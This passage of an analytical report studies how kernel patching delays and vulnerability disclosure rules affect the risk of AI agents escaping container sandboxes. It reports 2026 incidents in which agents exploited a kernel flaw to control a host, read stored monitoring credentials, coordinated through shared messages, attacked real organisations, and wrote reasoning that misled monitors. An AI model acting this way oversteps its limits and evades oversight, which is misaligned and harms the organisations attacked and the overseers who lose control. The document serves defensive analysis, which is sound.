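It also gives a reason not to copy every mainline change as fast as possible. Arch and Fedora, two distributions that move to a new major kernel version every two or three months, received almost all patches within 100 days. But they also took in every new mainline bug, while distributions that stayed on one version took in only about 2% to 18% of them. The newest kernel has the most fixes, but it may also have flaws that nobody has found yet.

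*Aftershock* has more recent figures, for 17 flaws that an AI agent exploited. The researchers tracked the fixes into monthly versions of Google's Android kernel and found 201 cases in which a vulnerable version later received a fix. The median delay after the public fix was 21.5 days. 39% of the cases were still unfixed after 30 days, and 25% after 60 days.

The median rises to at least 71.4 days if it includes 196 further cases in which the fix had not arrived when support or the study ended. But the medians also exclude 518 cases with no measurable vulnerable period, such as versions that already had the fix when Google created them. The vulnerable period of a newly created version is therefore often shorter than the medians.

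Fixes took far longer to reach phones. The median for Pixel firmware was 181 days, based on only eight cases, or 149.5 days counting from the CVE's publication. Phones are a poor model for servers, whose owners can usually install a new kernel as soon as the distribution releases it. The 21.5-day figure is more relevant to servers because it measures how long it takes to move a fix from one kernel version to another, which server distributions also have to do. It is still far longer than the agents in that study usually needed to build an exploit.

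### Patching without a restart

Live patching replaces faulty parts of the kernel while it is running, so the server team doesn't have to interrupt jobs or wait for a maintenance window. Canonical's Livepatch service supports Ubuntu Core, an edition of Ubuntu for embedded devices, on Intel and AMD processors from version 20 and on ARM processors from version 26, according to Help Net Security's *Canonical ships Ubuntu Core 26 with 15 years of security maintenance*.

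Live patching could cut the last two steps from weeks to hours on a host that runs agents around the clock. It doesn't shorten the earlier steps, because the supplier must first prepare a live patch for the exact kernel in use. Suppliers tend to do this for the most serious flaws, so a medium-priority flaw such as CVE-2026-80521 may not get a live patch. Some fixes are also hard to apply to a running kernel. For example, if a fix changes how the kernel arranges data in memory, existing data stays in the old arrangement.

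Live kernel patches also don't update runc, separately installed GPU drivers, or the programs that imitate hardware for a virtual machine. These need their own updates, and the team may have to restart the sandboxes that use them. A team that relies on live patching could go a year without restarting a host, so it would need another way to make sure this software is current.

### Replacing the host

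A team can also replace its hosts instead of repairing them. It builds a machine image (a complete copy of a server's disk) with the new kernel and runtime installed, then starts new hosts from it. New jobs go to the new hosts, and the team shuts down each old host when its last job ends. This suits agent sandboxes because most of them are disposable. It also updates all the components in the table together, as long as the image includes them all.

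If the team builds an image every night and lets no host run longer than three days, a new package will be running on every host about four days after its release. The team doesn't have to decide which flaws are urgent, and a fix that nobody labelled gets installed along with the rest. A faulty kernel would spread just as quickly, so the team should try each image on a few hosts first.

A new image is only as current as the packages in it. A team that rebuilt its Ubuntu hosts every night from 6 August to 23 September would have reinstalled the kernel with CVE-2026-80521 each time. Rebuilding also has to wait for jobs to end, so an agent that works on one task for two weeks keeps its host on the old kernel for that time unless the team moves or stops the agent.

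## What changes when the attacker is already inside

Much of the safety of a 30- or 90-day patch deadline comes from the work an outside attacker must do before exploiting a kernel flaw. An agent in a container skips most of that work.

### The steps an agent skips

| Step | Outside attacker | Agent in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Searches the internet for vulnerable machines | Is already on one |
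| Getting in | Needs another flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee | Has access from its first command |
| Running code | Has to get its own program to run on the server | Runs programs as part of its job |
| Learning the software versions | Often has to guess | Can usually see which kernel it shares with the host |
| Building the exploit | Has to do this | Has to do this too |
| Retrying | May lose its way in after a failed attempt | Can retry during the session, and often in the next one |

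The biggest difference is that an outsider must break in some other way before using a kernel flaw, whereas an agent already in a container may need only that flaw to escape.

Knowing the kernel version helps the agent because an exploit built for the wrong version may crash the server, which ends the attempt and alerts the owner. A virtual machine reduces this advantage, since the agent then sees the virtual machine's kernel and has to guess the host's version.

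Retrying is also easier for the agent. When an outsider's attempt fails, the server's owner may find the way in and close it, but a coding agent gets a new session the next morning unless someone noticed what it did the day before.

### What still stands in its way

Some obstacles are still harder for a contained agent than for an outsider. A criminal can search the internet and work for months on their own computer, while an agent without internet access has to rely on what it learned in training and what the company gives it. But the agent may be able to get around this restriction through the services it can still use. In July 2026, OpenAI's test environment gave its agents no direct internet access but let them install software packages, and they still got onto the internet.

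Monitoring can stop an agent if someone acts in time. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents in the environment gained control of a host through the kernel flaw at 15:59, and staff began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. Staff had already traced an alert on 27 June to the same kind of evaluation, but those on call advised that it did not have to stop. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

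Short sessions help too. The median kernel exploit in the *Aftershock* study took 14.3 hours of agent time, so an agent with one hour per session would rarely finish one alone. But it may have help from other agents. OpenAI's agents left messages and tools for one another in a shared service, and later agents picked them up. If sessions share storage, a one-hour limit may in effect give agents much longer.

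The agent also has to be capable of building the exploit, and it has to try. Cheap models often aren't capable enough, and most agents probably never try.

### How often a known flaw is open

Simple arithmetic shows how patching speed affects an agent's opportunities. Suppose that flaws which would let an agent take over a particular host become public at a rate of λ a year, and that each stays open on the host for W days. Each flaw then contributes W days, which makes λ × W days in a year. Dividing by 365 gives the average number open at any moment:

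average open = λ × W / 365

The chance that at least one is open depends on how the flaws are spread over the year. If they arrive at random and independently of one another, the number open at a given moment follows a Poisson distribution, and

chance that at least one is open = 1 − e^(−λW/365)

With an assumed 12 relevant flaws a year, the results are:

| Time each flaw stays open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open | Days a year with at least one open |
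|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.0 | 95% | 346 |
| 30 days | 1.0 | 63% | 229 |
| 14 days | 0.5 | 37% | 135 |
| 3 days | 0.1 | 9% | 34 |

A company that takes 90 days to patch therefore almost always has a known hole in its sandbox. Even a company that takes three days has one for about a month of the year, spread over a dozen short periods.

The figure of 12 relevant flaws a year is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real rate for a typical host. The Linux kernel received about 20 CVEs a day in July 2026, so 12 a year would be roughly one in 600. *Re* (Alsawaf, 2026) is a reply to someone who had posted to a mailing list about 432 kernel CVEs and thought it was no longer feasible to prioritise individual kernel changes. If experts can't sort the flaws, they can't count the relevant ones either. The rate would be lower for a well-restricted container or a virtual machine than for a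 container with loose settings. AI could also raise the rate. At 50 relevant flaws a year, a host that gets every fix within three days would still have at least one open 34% of the time.

Flaws also tend to come in groups, because researchers who find one often look for others like it. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) covers three related kernel flaws that became public in May, soon after the similar Copy Fail flaw. If the 12 flaws came in four groups of three, the average number open would stay the same, but the chance that at least one is open would fall to 63% for a 90-day delay, 28% for 30 days and 3% for three days. However, an agent that found one flaw open would usually find three.

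The most important assumption is that W runs from the day the flaw becomes public until the fixed kernel is running, so it is often longer than the company's deadline. If the Linux supplier takes three weeks to release a package and the company installs it three days later, W is 24 days and the chance is 55%, not the 9% that a three-day W would give. The formula also leaves out zero-days, which attackers can exploit before the flaw becomes public.

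To escape through an open flaw, the agent still has to learn about it, decide to use it, build a working exploit and avoid being stopped, all before the fix arrives. The percentages show only how often it would have the opportunity.

### Why average exploitation rates mislead

Attackers exploit roughly 1% of new CVEs, but that rate mostly reflects which flaws criminals choose. Multiplying it by the 12 flaws is therefore not a sound way to conclude that a host will have trouble about once every eight years.

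For example, UW–Madison said in an undated notice that exploit code for the kernel flaw in the OpenAI incident was public but that there were no reports of attacks. EPSS, a widely used score, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere within the next 30 days. At the start of September, this flaw's score was 1% in an online entry that combines EPSS with NVD data. By then, OpenAI's agents had already used the flaw and CISA had listed it as exploited. SecurityWeek found no reports of exploitation other than OpenAI's. The score may have been a reasonable forecast of criminal attacks worldwide, but it didn't help the team running that host.

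Suppose 1,000 companies leave the same flaw open for a month, and one of them has an agent that tries to exploit it, with an even chance of success. The average risk across the companies is one in 2,000, but the risk at that company is one in two. A company can't tell from the average whether it has such an agent. If one company does, others that give the same model similar work may too, because copies of a model share its tendencies.

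Fast patching is a much weaker defence against an agent that keeps trying to exploit a flaw than against one that rarely tries. Suppose an exploit takes 14.3 hours to build and always works, and the agent starts an attempt at a random moment. If it has a 0.1% chance of starting on any given day, its chance of succeeding before the fix arrives is about 2.9% with a 30-day delay and 0.24% with a three-day delay, a reduction of more than nine-tenths. If it starts an attempt once a day on average, its chance of succeeding is nearly 100% with the 30-day delay and still 91% with the three-day one.

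Retries add to the risk, but only up to a point. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 2% chance of success on each would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Attempts are rarely independent, because an agent often fails for the same reason each time. In the kernel tests by Pu and colleagues, repeated runs soon stopped adding successes.

### Tests that told the agent to escape

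Two tests address whether agents can use known flaws to get out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that models can exploit known flaws in a sandbox. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports an August test at the security company Trail of Bits in which updating the host removed some openings but not all.

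In both tests, the agent was told to escape, and no security team tried to stop it. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent was not confined to the sandbox, which made its work easier. The results are good evidence of what models can do under favourable conditions, but they don't show how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work.

The tests are more relevant to hijacked agents, because a hijacker can tell the agent to escape, just as the testers did. But the attack works only if the agent follows the planted instructions, and the hijacker may have less control over it than a tester who can restart it and answer its questions.

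### The 2026 incidents, sorted by cause

The incidents that AI developers and AISI disclosed in 2026 are better evidence of what agents do when they haven't been told to escape. Most did not involve late patches.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and later said they had reached the internet through a zero-day in a package service. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July after a review of 141,006 test runs, describes three incidents in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open and Claude used it to break into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, with the same cause. Its wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

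Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case in which OpenAI models were mistakenly given internet access during a test by the security company Irregular, and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that were deliberately given internet access and used it to target real people and organisations. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

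| Incident | What the agents relied on | Could a patch deadline have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, 26 June to 4 July | A zero-day | No |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July | Zero-days and exposed credentials | No |
| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | A known kernel flaw | Yes, if it was short enough |
| Anthropic, four incidents, the earliest in January | Internet access left open by mistake | No |
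| OpenAI's test with Irregular | Internet access given by mistake | No |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Internet access given on purpose | No |

By this count, one of the nine incidents involved a known flaw that had a fix. A second may have too. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents separately gained control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox, but it doesn't give the cause.

The sample is too small and selective to show how often these incidents happen. Developers disclose them voluntarily, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said US transparency laws would not have covered them (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

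### How short a deadline would have been short enough

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) gives 1 July as the date when the flaw the agents used on 19 July became public. That was three days before the CVE came out and 18 days before the agents used the flaw. An earlier version of the notice shows that Red Hat had begun releasing fixes by 6 July. Red Hat had released all of them by 14 July.

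OpenAI has not said which version of Linux the host ran. If a company had been running the affected version of Red Hat's system and the patched package came out on 14 July, a three-day deadline would have expired on 17 July, two days before the agents acted. A 14-day deadline would have expired on 28 July and a 30-day one on 13 August.

A company that waited for CISA to add the flaw to its KEV catalog would have acted at least 39 days after the agents used it, because CISA did not list it until 27 August.

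Patching the kernel flaw on time would not have prevented all the damage on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. By OpenAI's timeline, this happened more than an hour before they used the flaw to gain control of the host. Other agents had already regained administrator access that day by another route, using material left over from earlier break-ins.

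### Would an agent try?

Nobody told the agents in these nine incidents to leave a sandbox or attack a real organisation. But they were all in cybersecurity tests where the task was to break into something, and most ran without the safeguards that customers get. The incidents are closer to ordinary use than tests in which an agent is told to escape, but they are still far from ordinary work such as a coding agent fixing a payroll program.

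OpenAI's analysis suggests that impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join in. Ordinary companies also give agents tasks that can't be done as described, for example because a file is missing or a password has expired.

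The instructions and software around the model also make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the set-up its customers use, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. However, the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself. A company that builds its own agent on an open-weight model may not have comparable protections.

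Some models also misbehave more often than others. In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds (21%), compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one.

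The rate in Anthropic's first review was much lower than these figures, with six of the 141,006 runs leading to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But most of those runs never put the model in a situation like the one in the simulation. The risk can therefore be high in particular situations even when the average is very low, and a company can't easily tell in advance which of its tasks will create those situations.

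The strongest counter-evidence is that none of AISI's agents tried to break out of their sandbox, even when they were deceiving strangers on the internet. Anthropic likewise said in July that Claude had made no deliberate attempt to escape. These findings may suggest that few agents would ever attack a sandbox, but both groups of agents already had internet access and little reason to break out. In OpenAI's environment, where direct internet access was blocked, agents did attack the barriers. Anthropic has since tested its models on tasks they could complete only by probing or breaking the sandbox boundary, and found Mythos 5 the most prone to leave.

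Anthropic has also come to trust its models' stated reasons less. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real, and that the model's written reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's own monitors. OpenAI's tests of a newer model, Astra, found that its written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune. These problems make it harder to measure a model's willingness to misbehave and to notice when an agent is about to do so.

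There is less evidence from ordinary use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened during real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. The incidents show that agents also overstep outside tests, but the rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many sessions passed without an incident. No public report describes an agent in ordinary use taking over its host through an unpatched kernel flaw.

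Even a very low rate of escape attempts could matter to a large user. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent sessions a year, and the agent looks for a way out of its sandbox in one of every 10,000, or five times a year. With 12 relevant flaws a year and a 30-day patching delay, about three of those five attempts would come while a known flaw was unpatched. With a three-day delay, about one attempt every two years would. If better instructions made attempts 100 times rarer, the company could keep the 30-day delay and expect such an attempt only about once in 30 years.

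## How disclosure rules decide what an agent can know

Someone who finds a flaw usually keeps it secret while the software's maker prepares a fix. A disclosure deadline is the longest the finder will wait before publishing. A remediation deadline limits how long a user may take to install the fix. The two are easy to confuse because both are often 90 days. The remediation period usually starts when the fix comes out, so a host can be vulnerable for both periods combined.

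Suppose a researcher reports a kernel flaw on 2 March 2026 and promises to publish the details after 90 days, on 31 May. The supplier releases its fix that day. A company with a 90-day remediation deadline then has until 29 August to install it, so it can follow its policy and still run the vulnerable kernel for 180 days after the report. Only the researcher and the supplier are supposed to know about the flaw before 31 May, but an agent with web access can read both the fix and the details during the 90 days the company has to install it.

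If the supplier releases the fix on 18 April instead, the company has until 17 July, and the total falls to 137 days. The details still come out on 31 May, so the host may run for 47 days with a full description of its flaw online.

Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is released does no harm as long as the secret holds. If an agent finds the same flaw on day 20 and the fix comes on day 90, the agent has 70 days to exploit it, and no patching policy can shorten that time.

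### The main policies

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has done much to make 90 days the usual patch deadline. From 2021 it gave suppliers 90 days to release a fix, then waited another 30 before publishing details. On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whenever the fix came out. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

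In the example with the April fix, the details would have gone online on 18 May under the old rule, but go online on 31 May under the new one. For now, the change gives quickly fixed flaws a longer quiet period and removes it for flaws fixed at the last minute. Under the 30-day rule, the details would come out on 1 April, 17 days before the fix.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published an early notice of each report within about a week, giving the supplier, the product and the report's date but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the maker of a component often has a fix long before the companies that build products from it do, and that those companies learn from the notice to expect one. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps this practice, sets a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using, and records only five exceptions to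 its deadlines in 12 years.

CERT/CC has long published flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Linux distributions share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list that has traditionally limited embargoes to 14 days. That is enough time to package a fix, but rarely enough to write a difficult one from scratch. Distributions sometimes get less warning. Red Hat and Ubuntu, for example, had no packages ready when the fix for the October networking flaw came out.

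AI developers now need such policies too, because their models find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's 90-day limit to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. The new limits apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days.

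Under the same policy, Anthropic promises to share details once a patch is released, but also to wait about 30 days after the patch before publishing "full technical details". In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity called similar wording in the policy's earlier version contradictory. The wording probably means that Anthropic announces the flaw with the patch and explains it fully about a month later. A critical flaw fixed on day 30 would then stay partly secret until about day 60.

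OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timeline for disclosure. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer does not respond. The policy therefore sets no date for publishing the 948 Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI's unreleased model found.

| Policy | Longest normal wait | If the fix comes early |
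|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days to fix | Details 30 days after the fix |
| Google Project Zero, now | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Details on the same date as before |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually published with the fix |
| Linux distributions' private list | 14 days | Published with the fix |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 or 45 days | Full details about 30 days after the fix |
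| OpenAI | No fixed limit | Usually needs the maintainer's consent |

### The case for publishing sooner, and against it

The main argument for disclosure deadlines is that suppliers respond to them. Google Project Zero (2019) says its researchers had let suppliers choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months. Under deadlines, suppliers had released a fix before publication for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws by July 2025. That rate may overstate the effect of deadlines, since some suppliers put Project Zero's reports ahead of others that had no deadline.

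Publishing also lets users protect themselves. A company that knows its hosts have a serious kernel flaw can switch off the affected feature or stop its agents until a fix arrives. The argument for waiting is that publishing informs attackers too, many of whom would not have found the flaw on their own.

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) put these arguments into an economic model. A public body chooses how long a flaw stays secret, and the supplier chooses when to release a patch. The supplier pays for fast work but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it patches later than would be best for everyone. A shorter secret period pushes it to patch sooner, but one that is too short exposes users before the patch is ready. The best length depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own, how much publication helps them,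 and how strongly the supplier responds. They also found that more time doesn't always produce a better patch, and that the secret period should be shorter when some users have workarounds. This last finding fits agent hosts well, because their owners have a workaround in pausing the agents.

AI changes this calculation in two opposing ways. If models make it easier for others to find the same flaw, secrecy protects users less and the deadline should be shorter. But if models can build an exploit within hours of publication, publishing an unfixed flaw does more harm. Project Zero used to argue that the few flaws it published without a fix helped attackers little, because turning a report into a practical attack took substantial work. The exploit-building experiments of 2026 weaken that argument considerably, so a 30-day disclosure deadline is an improvement only if most suppliers can meet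 it.

According to Silvanovich, suppliers told Project Zero they feared that an immediate cut to the deadline would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands, and that developers would fix flaws with deadlines before more severe ones without them. Some suppliers might also decide that the deadline was impossible and stop trying to meet it. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in steps partly for these reasons.

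A PHP flaw fixed in October 2026 shows how tight a 30-day deadline would be. The security company Wiz reported the serious flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, on 24 August. According to the timeline reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), PHP's developers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released a fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 23 September, two days after the acknowledgement and four weeks before the fix. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have expired on 8 October. A leak in the disclosure process broke the long embargo just before it ended, and exploits were circulating the night before the release.

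Many of the people who would have to work faster are volunteers. According to Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026), the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give them a rest. It still published 34 CVEs in September, more than in any earlier month. If a non-urgent report had arrived on the first day of the break, almost two-thirds of a 30-day deadline would have passed before anyone dealt with it.

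### How often two people find the same flaw

A long embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often somebody does. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits held by a private group and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used more than 4,300 reported flaws and put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. For Android flaws, the rate was about 20% within 90 days. The two studies looked at very different flaws, which probably explains much of the gap.

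If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, and p is the chance over 90 days, then the chance over t days is

1 − (1 − p)^(t/90)

With p at 20%, the chance that someone else finds the flaw during a 30-day embargo is 7%. If AI has raised p to 60%, that chance is 26%, which is higher than the Android figure for the full 90 days. Shorter deadlines would then only partly offset the added risk. Not every rediscovery is dangerous, since the other finder may also be a defender who reports the flaw.

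Nobody has published a comparable rate for 2026. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which at least suggests that other teams with good models could do the same. In one case Garrity cites, a group called AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

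Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of duplicates therefore shows, at most, that similar searches by Anthropic's models often lead to the same flaw. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic marked well over 1,600 of its findings as duplicates and takes this as a sign that others are finding them first, but the figure is not evidence of such rediscovery.

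Some maintainers have considered treating every AI-found flaw as if it were already public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), a coordinator for large open-source projects, writes that their private process, with its 90-day maximum, was "bursting at the seams". But Stanley also lists the counter-argument that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying anyone could find a flaw with one is like saying anyone could find it with enough time and money.

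This objection is somewhat persuasive for ordinary software that few people would pay to search. It is less so for the Linux kernel, because OpenAI's model found flaws there quite cheaply. An agent trying to leave a sandbox can also use any flaw that gives it control of the host, so its chance of finding one is higher than the rediscovery rate for any single flaw.

### Secrecy after the fix

Keeping a flaw secret protects a host much less once the fix is public, because the fix shows where the error was. Project Zero has long held that publishing a source code patch is usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw. Silvanovich now suggests treating the time from patch to exploit as zero, calling this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

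The Firefox exploits that Xiao and colleagues describe support this, because Mythos Preview built them without an advisory or a bug report. More detail might have helped it with the flaws it could not exploit. The model that Pu and colleagues tested caused fewer kernel crashes when it did not have the developers' notes. Withholding information can therefore still stop some attempts, especially by weaker models.

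Withholding details also makes defenders' work harder. Attackers can study a fix closely because one good exploit makes the effort worthwhile. A server team with hundreds of fixes to install can't study them all, and without details it may not realise which one matters to a host that runs agents. Silvanovich objects that the old 30-day wait creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has shortened its own wait from 45 days to 30, but keeps one so that users have time to install the fix.

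For Linux, Project Zero has the better argument, because the details help defenders more than they help a capable agent. Anthropic's wait makes more sense for software whose fixes are hard to read, though the Windows experiment suggests that waiting gains days at best.

Even a partial hint may be enough for an agent. According to Willison (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that his website received suspicious requests within about ten minutes of someone sharing a patch for discussion. Automated scanners probe websites all the time, so the timing alone proves little. But his own agents could also find the flaw when they knew only roughly what it was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that open-source projects will need to change how they respond to security problems.

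In 2025 Willis called Project Zero's early notices "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That is still true of a notice that names only the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code, but a notice that names one small driver narrows the search far more.

### Project Glasswing and the list of open flaws

When a model finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, its developer holds a growing list of unfixed flaws in other people's software. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 critical and high-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

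Anthropic separately publishes counts for the open-source flaws it handles itself. On 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), they were:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
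| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had sent them. The share of real flaws patched may be higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings without outside review, and some of those may be false alarms. Only the other 1,862 had gone through that review, although the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings. Some of the confirmed findings that Anthropic did not report are duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not fix, but Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many others.

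In June, Garrity counted 23,019 candidates, of which Anthropic had reported 1,596, and estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the rest. By November, the unreported backlog had grown from about 21,400 to about 32,900. Many of these candidates will turn out to be harmless or duplicates, so the number of real flaws is smaller.

Outsiders disagree about how to read these numbers. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes because it relies on the status shown in Anthropic's public ledger. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. KIberblick (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German check of VulnCheck's criticism, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix flaws in their own products without the fixes appearing in Anthropic's counts.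 VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, but we can infer little about an agent inside a sandbox from this or other exploitation statistics.

Some of the flaws that Anthropic has published are in the software around agents, including the Linux kernel, runc and Firecracker, a tool for running small virtual machines. For the flaws it has not yet published, the ledger shows a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later that Anthropic had recorded the finding, without revealing what it was.

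The hashes hide the details from outsiders, but not from an agent that can read the developer's own files. The July incident at OpenAI gives developers good reason to keep such a list of flaws well away from their agents. A similar model could also find the same flaws without the list. If open-weight models keep lagging by the usual amount, by the middle of 2027 they could find many of the flaws that Anthropic's models found in November.

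A disclosure deadline starts only when the finder reports the flaw, so a candidate still waiting for review has no deadline. Anthropic also agrees on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings, which keeps their workload manageable but lengthens the list of unreported flaws. In November, Anthropic said that some reported critical and high-severity flaws had passed its 90-day limit without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

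### The rise in severe CVEs

The number of published flaws has also risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 7,995 new CVEs rated critical or high severity in November 2026, about five times the monthly average for 2025. The October figure was slightly higher, at 8,492, so the rise may be slowing. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a mid-year industry forecast of roughly 66,000 CVEs of all severities for 2026. By Epoch AI's count, the year's total passed that number in September.

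The increase includes serious flaws at major organisations, not just trivial bugs reported by minor ones. Among 21 major suppliers and open-source projects, critical and high-severity CVEs reached about 2,500 in July, compared with a record of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to AI making flaws easier to find, but adds that more people may also be looking for them.

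Most of these flaws existed already, so more CVEs don't mean that software has become worse, and finding flaws is the first step towards removing them. But every published flaw makes slow patching more dangerous. If flaws that threaten a sandbox had also become five times as common, the 12 a year assumed earlier would become 60, though nobody has measured whether they have risen that much.

### What an agent can learn

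Disclosure rules matter most for an agent with web access. It can read an advisory on the day it comes out, compare the affected versions with the kernel it is running on, and look up the fix. Even a public discussion of a patch can be enough for it to start working on an attack.

Without web access, an agent has to rely partly on its training data, which is always some months old. The Windows experiment was published in June 2026, and its models' training data could not have included flaws from that January. A host that gets its fixes within 90 days is therefore fairly safe from an agent that relies on training data alone, but a host still running last year's kernel is at risk because its flaws may be in that data.

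The company may also pass on the information by accident. An agent that helps with maintenance might read a ticket about an urgent kernel update or an email explaining why the servers must restart on Friday. Developers who use AI to write a fix during an embargo run a similar risk. Stanley advises colleagues to be careful with public or shared AI services when working on unpublished flaws.

An agent that can find flaws itself does not need anyone to disclose them. It can examine the kernel's public source code if the company has given it a copy, or work from what it remembers of the code. A short disclosure deadline may get a flaw fixed before the agent finds it, but keeping the flaw secret does not stop the agent from looking. Finding a new flaw is usually harder than working from a published fix, so withholding web access still helps against weaker models, though it helps least against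 models that can find kernel flaws on their own.

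## What can replace a calendar deadline on a host that runs an agent

AI agents have built working kernel exploits in less than a day, while Linux suppliers sometimes take weeks to release a fixed package. Cutting a 30-day deadline to 14 days shortens only the delay after the package is released. A company also controls whether the agent runs while a flaw is unpatched, how much of the host's software it can reach, and what it would find if it escaped the sandbox.

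### Installing fixes within hours

A team that installs every fix within a few hours of its release removes almost all of the patching delay it controls. But it has to restart hosts often, except where live patching works, and it has little time to test the fixes.

Fast patching fails when there is no package to install. A Red Hat customer that patched the October networking flaw within four hours of the package's release would still have been exposed for 17 days. A few hours can also be too long. If a team installs new packages every midnight, a fix may wait up to 24 hours, while the median exploit in the *Aftershock* study took 14.3 hours. Same-day patching would beat many attempts but not the fastest.

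### Starting each session on a fresh machine

A company can give each agent session a newly built host and delete it when the session ends. Patching every host then takes as long as the supplier needs to release a fixed package, plus the time to build an image and the length of the longest session. An attacking agent has to start over in each session unless files or notes carry over.

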